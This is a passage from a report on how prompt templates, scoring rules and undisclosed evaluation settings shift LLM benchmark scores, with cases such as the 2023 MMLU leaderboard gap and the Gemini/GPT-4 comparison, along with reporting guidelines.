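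As an evaluator tests more templates, the spread tends to grow and the minimum tends to fall, while quantiles don't consistently move in either direction. The spread also doesn't measure how accurate a model is, since a model that is always wrong has a spread of zero. Noël recommends publishing the score for every template so that readers can calculate the summary they need.

### Whether the wrappers represent real use

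The generalizability coefficient, G, treats wrappers as a random sample of those that people might use, but in these studies researchers wrote or generated them. *Brittlebench* applies typing errors with a probability of 50 per cent per word, far more than most users make, and acknowledges that harsher changes would automatically raise the prompt's share of the variance. Removing the quotation-mark condition from the rough calculation above and keeping the other 15 cuts the interaction from about 5 squared points to 2.3 and raises G from 0.72 to 0.86.

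A set of prompts can also be too uniform. Kishore warns that near-identical paraphrases hide the effect of wording, while paraphrases that change the marking criteria exaggerate it. He advises having two experts confirm that the prompts are equivalent. Messing requires that all variants keep the same task, answer format and scoring. These rules ensure that the prompts measure the same thing, but not that each prompt is as common in practice as in the test. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats plain prompts, step-by-step reasoning and simulated document retrieval as a sample of common strategies. Three is a very small sample for estimating a variance, and the strategies differ in procedure as well as wording.

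Noël considers the objection that the 36 wrappers are unusually diverse, and replies that the correlations in the two published studies both fall within the wrappers' range of −0.99 to +0.94. This is weak support, because that range covers 96 per cent of possible correlations and almost any published result would fall inside it. The reply is also no evidence of how often researchers would choose wrappers like the extreme ones. Noël accepts that the size of the wrapper component is specific to this design.

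The objection matters less when a researcher only wants to show that a ranking depends on the wrapper, because two reasonable wrappers that reverse the ranking show this, however rare they are. To claim that prompts cause half of the variance, or that ten wrappers are enough, the researcher needs to know how common each kind of wrapper is. A company can get that information from its own records, sample wrappers in proportion to their use, and calculate G for its own users. Developers of public benchmarks usually have no such records, and Maia Polo and colleagues list the choice of templates among the limitations of their method.

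## What papers, leaderboards and laboratories disclose

To work out how much of a published score comes from the prompt, a reader needs to know the exact template, the system prompt, the chat template, the extraction rule, how many variants the evaluator tried, and whether every model received the same prompt. Published results usually include only some of this information, and often give just the name of the benchmark. Two well-known disputes from 2023 show what can go wrong.

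### Three versions of MMLU

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models, noticed that LLaMA-65B scored far lower on MMLU than Meta had reported. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the evaluation code. Meta had adapted the original program by MMLU's developers, while the leaderboard used lm-evaluation-harness. Hugging Face ran both programs, and HELM's as well, on the same models:

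| MMLU accuracy, per cent | Original code | HELM | lm-evaluation-harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

All three programs used similar prompts with five solved examples. HELM and the harness put "Question:" before each question. The harness also added "Choices:" before the options and left out the opening line that named the subject.

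The scoring rules differed more. The original code compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. HELM had the model write its answer and checked it against the correct letter. The harness compared the probabilities of complete answers, each with a letter and the option's text.

The scoring rule is the more likely cause of the gap, but the harness changed the prompt and the scoring together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The size of the effect varied widely between models. Moving from the original code to the harness lowered LLaMA-65B's score by 14.8 points and Falcon-40B's by only 3.1, so LLaMA went from 7.8 points ahead of Falcon to 3.9 points behind.

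The harness's developers later changed its MMLU test to match the original, so "MMLU, lm-evaluation-harness" identifies a procedure only if the evaluator adds the version. Hugging Face listed the exact version of each program it had used.

### Gemini and GPT-4

In the MMLU dispute, the competing scores came from different organisations. In December 2023, Google put results from different prompting methods into a single comparison. Its technical report, *Gemini* (2023), announced that Gemini Ultra had reached 90.04 per cent on MMLU, against a previous record of 86.4 per cent. The record belonged to GPT-4, which had answered after five solved examples. Gemini had used a more elaborate method called CoT@32:

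1. The model writes 32 answers to each question, with reasoning.
2. If enough of them agree, their shared answer counts.
3. Otherwise the program takes the answer that the model gives without reasoning.

Google chose the required level of agreement for each model on validation data. The report's main table also gives the results that the headline comparison left out:

| MMLU accuracy, per cent | Five solved examples | CoT@32 | Gain |
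|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 83.7 | 90.0 | 6.3 |
| GPT-4 | 86.4 | 87.3 | 0.9 |

On MMLU, GPT-4 leads Gemini by 2.7 points with five examples and trails it by the same margin with CoT@32. The headline gap of 3.6 points comes from comparing Gemini's better method with GPT-4's worse one. The news site The Decoder noted at the time that Google's launch presentation had omitted the less favourable figure. It also reported Microsoft's announcement the following week that GPT-4 had scored 90.10 per cent with another complex method. That put GPT-4 ahead by 0.06 points, or about eight of MMLU's 14,042 questions.

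The same table has a larger mismatch lower in the model range. It compares Gemini Pro's 79.1 per cent, based on eight reasoned answers per question, with GPT-3.5's 70 per cent, based on a prompt with five examples. Gemini Pro's lead shrinks to 1.8 points when both models are given five examples. An independent comparison, *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023), found Gemini Pro slightly behind GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU.

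Google labeled the method under each figure, which is how readers discovered that the 90 and the 86 came from different testing methods. Without those labels, nobody outside the company could have known this.

### Prompts in published code

Evaluators can also disclose a prompt by publishing the program that builds it. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares the default settings of four open-source libraries for GPQA-Diamond, the set of 198 difficult science questions:

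| Library | System prompt | Temperature | Template asks for step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness | None | 0 | Yes |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | Depends on the model | 0.5 | Yes |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | None | 1.0 | No |
| Groq's openbench | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 | No |

Two of the four libraries come from OpenAI but use different templates and temperatures, so "OpenAI's GPQA score" is ambiguous unless the company names the library it used.

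In simple-evals, all models get the same question template but not the same system prompt. Models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 get the sentence about a helpful assistant, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet get a much longer text, and reasoning models get none. A reader who sees only the scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude cannot tell that their system prompts differ, though the code shows it. Published code typically contains only the final template, without the ones its developers tried and rejected.

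The choice of prompt may matter little on GPQA-Diamond. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss with different prompts and temperatures and measured scores between 74 and 80 per cent, but repeated runs of the same set-up varied about as much. It also found that developers' own GPQA-Diamond scores match those of independent evaluators. However, the test has only 198 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 3 points, and a real prompt effect of 2 or 3 points could easily have gone undetected.

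### Measured rates of disclosure

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, audited about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. They checked whether each result came with the minimum information needed to rerun the test. For ordinary tests, they required only the temperature and the limit on reply length. Of some 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5 per cent lacked at least one required item. The database has a field for the prompt template, but a result could pass the check without any information about its prompt.

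Developers disclosed fewer settings than independent evaluators did. The database had results from both for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. The independent results included 16.6 per cent of the required settings on average, and the developers' results included none. These figures may overstate the difference, because much of the database comes from automated copying of leaderboards and other sources. The copying could pick up a developer's score and miss settings that were public but hard to find, such as those printed in an appendix. *EvalCards (2025)*, an earlier proposal for short evaluation summaries, describes a similar difficulty in gathering consistent details for just three popular models.

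Conflicting scores are hard to resolve when the test settings are unreported. On MMLU-Pro, QwQ-32B scored 76.4 per cent in tests by Artificial Analysis, 70.4 on the benchmark's own leaderboard and 12.0 on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Guessing among ten options would give 10 per cent, so the lowest score probably reflects that leaderboard's prompt, scoring or scale more than the model's knowledge. The audit also lists scores of 20.9 and 61.8 per cent for "Llama 3.2" from two organisations, but this example is weaker because Meta released several models of different sizes under that name. The number of such conflicts is also uncertain. The paper's text reports 6 models with clearly different MMLU-Pro scores, but a picture of its interface shows 82 out of 172.

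In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) built a shared database from 31 formats in which evaluators store results. Averaged over the formats, 23 per cent of entries include the temperature and 27 per cent name the service or platform that ran the model. The platform may change the prompt by applying its own chat template or, as with the hidden dates, inserting text that the evaluator never wrote.

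For research papers, there are direct figures on prompts. *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026) examined what papers in that field report:

| What the paper includes | Share of papers, per cent |
|---|---|
| Name of the model | 92.3 |
| Prompts, word for word | 69.6 |
| Any mention of refining or tuning the prompts | 46.5 |
| Results for different versions of the prompt | 44.1 |
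| Prompting as a possible threat to the conclusions | 23.4 |
| Exact version of the model | 16.4 |

Most of these papers give enough detail for a reader to copy the prompt, but few identify the model precisely enough for a reader to repeat the experiment. The 46.5 per cent figure doesn't show how often papers that tuned their prompts report it, because a reader can't tell whether the other papers did no tuning or left it out. Software engineering may also be unusually open, since its researchers are used to publishing code. Many of its tasks are not classification.

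### What standards and guidelines ask for

In response to the confusion over MMLU, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) introduced a leaderboard that uses simple, standardised prompts and publishes every prompt and model prediction.

This openness lets outsiders find errors that they could not detect from a score alone. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared the results item by item. On one reasoning task, the published replies from a Pythia model were blank and had scored zero, but the same model wrote text in the rerun. On a task about matching database records, the rerun followed the same recipe but drew different items from the dataset because other software had changed the order of the rows. Even a complete description of the prompt would not have revealed either problem.

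Government bodies have begun to write guidance as well. In January 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, published a draft, which its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes as voluntary and preliminary. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, built on that draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Under its guidance, evaluators should always score all models by the same criteria, but whether they should use the same prompt depends on their purpose. To find out what a model is capable of, they may need to adapt the prompt to it.

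Evaluators who adapt prompts should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. They should also divide the items into separate sets, with two to five items for first experiments, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning and 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. The network calls these shares a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of a set usually matters more, so a very large benchmark needn't give 70 per cent of its items to tuning. A small benchmark would have few items left for the final score. On GPQA-Diamond, the final set would have 40 to 60 questions, and an accuracy of 77 per cent would have a standard error of about 6 points.

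The guidance has two gaps for a reader who wants to compare models. Evaluators are asked to keep full logs, including prompt templates and scoring settings, but they need not publish them. The listed records also don't include a score for every model under one shared prompt. Without those scores, the reader cannot separate the benefit of tuning the prompt from the difference between the models.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), proposes that evaluators publish the model version, temperature, and system and user prompts in enough detail for others to repeat the test or relate it to their own use. It also proposes that, if a model judge did the scoring, they publish its version and prompt.

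Academic guidelines differ on which prompt to use. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of 72 papers in security research, recommends tuning the prompt for every combination of task and model or, if that isn't possible, testing how variations in wording affect the results. It exempts studies where tuning doesn't apply, such as those with a fixed set-up that maps program code to labels, provided that researchers state this in their paper. The exemption makes sense for a trained classifier without a written prompt, but the prompt for a prompted classifier can be tuned like any other. *TaMPERing with Large Language Models* (2025), a guide for research on public administration, leaves the choice of prompt to researchers but requires them to report the full wording of prompts and templates.

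### Two ways to describe the same tuning

Suppose a paper reports that model A scored 84.0 per cent on a classification test and model B 82.5, and describes its method in one sentence:

> Prompts were adjusted per model for accuracy and instruction-following.

This sentence would be true if the researchers had looked at five practice items, seen that one model put its labels in a code fence, and added a line to prevent it. It would also be true if they had tried a hundred prompts for model A and two for model B, all on the test items, and kept the best. The scores are probably sound in the first case, but in the second, selection alone could have inflated A's score by several points.

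A more informative version, with invented details, might read:

> We wrote 12 templates and ran each model with all of them on 300 items outside the test set (3,600 calls per model). For each model, we kept the most accurate template among those with at least 98 per cent usable replies. On the 1,000 test items, model A scored 84.0 per cent with its own template and 79.0 with template 1, which we had chosen beforehand as the shared prompt. Model B scored 82.5 per cent with its own template and 81.5 with template 1. We counted unusable replies as wrong. The appendix contains all templates, system prompts and the extraction rule.

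The two descriptions support different comparisons:

| Reader's question | Short version | Detailed version |
|---|---|---|
| Which model did better with the same prompt? | Unknown | B, by 2.5 points |
| Which did better after equal tuning? | Unknown, since the effort may have differed | A, by 1.5 points |
| How much did the chosen template add? | Unknown | 5 points for A, 1 for B |
| Could selection on the test items have raised the scores? | Possibly | No |
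| Which model is more reliable with a new prompt? | Unknown | Unknown |

Either lead could still be due to chance. If the models' errors were independent, the difference between two scores on 1,000 items would have a standard error of about 1.7 points, so neither lead would be statistically significant. Publishing the results for each item would allow a more precise comparison, because both models answered the same questions.

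Answering the last question in the table requires results for more than two templates. The researchers already have these results because they ran all 12 templates on the 300 selection items. They could report each model's average and lowest accuracy and parseability on those items in one more sentence, with no more model calls.

### Length, leaked test items and secret prompts

The detailed description takes about 100 words, which fits even in a short paper, and the templates can go in an appendix or a public file. Filling in the same information for many models is more work. Reuel and colleagues designed their system to collect what it can from existing records because, they note, researchers have rarely adopted documentation that requires new forms. Batzner and colleagues provide programs that convert the logs of common evaluation tools, including HELM and lm-evaluation-harness, so an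 evaluator who uses one of these tools can publish the settings without retyping them.

Leakage is a stronger reason to withhold material. If test questions appear online, developers may train new models on them, deliberately or not. ISED therefore recommends keeping part of a test set private, but warns that a small private part doesn't help much, because developers can use the published questions to generate similar training data. This concern applies to test items but not to templates, which have an empty slot where the item goes. An evaluator can therefore publish a template in full and take any solved examples from outside the test. HELM's complete prompts include the MMLU questions, but those were already public.

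Publishing a template carries a smaller risk, since a developer could train a model on that exact format, as PayPal did for its own system. An evaluator could guard against this by publishing most of the templates and keeping a few equivalent ones private for later checks. A model that does much better with the published templates than with the private ones has probably adapted to the published ones.

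*Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reports that most developers of large models keep their system prompts confidential to protect proprietary information, make attacks harder and preserve safety rules. Some publish theirs voluntarily, and policies in the United States and the European Union have begun to require or encourage disclosure in certain cases. But companies can change a system prompt at short notice, so a published version may not be the one in use during a test.

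An outside evaluator can't disclose a prompt that the company hides, but they can report any system prompt of their own, the date, the exact model name and whether they used the API or the chatbot. *Chasing Shadows* recommends reporting the last three. A company that regards its tuned classification prompt as a trade secret can still publish the number of variants, the selection data, the search budget and each model's score with an ordinary shared prompt. Outsiders could then rerun the shared-prompt test and would have to trust the company only about the gain from tuning.
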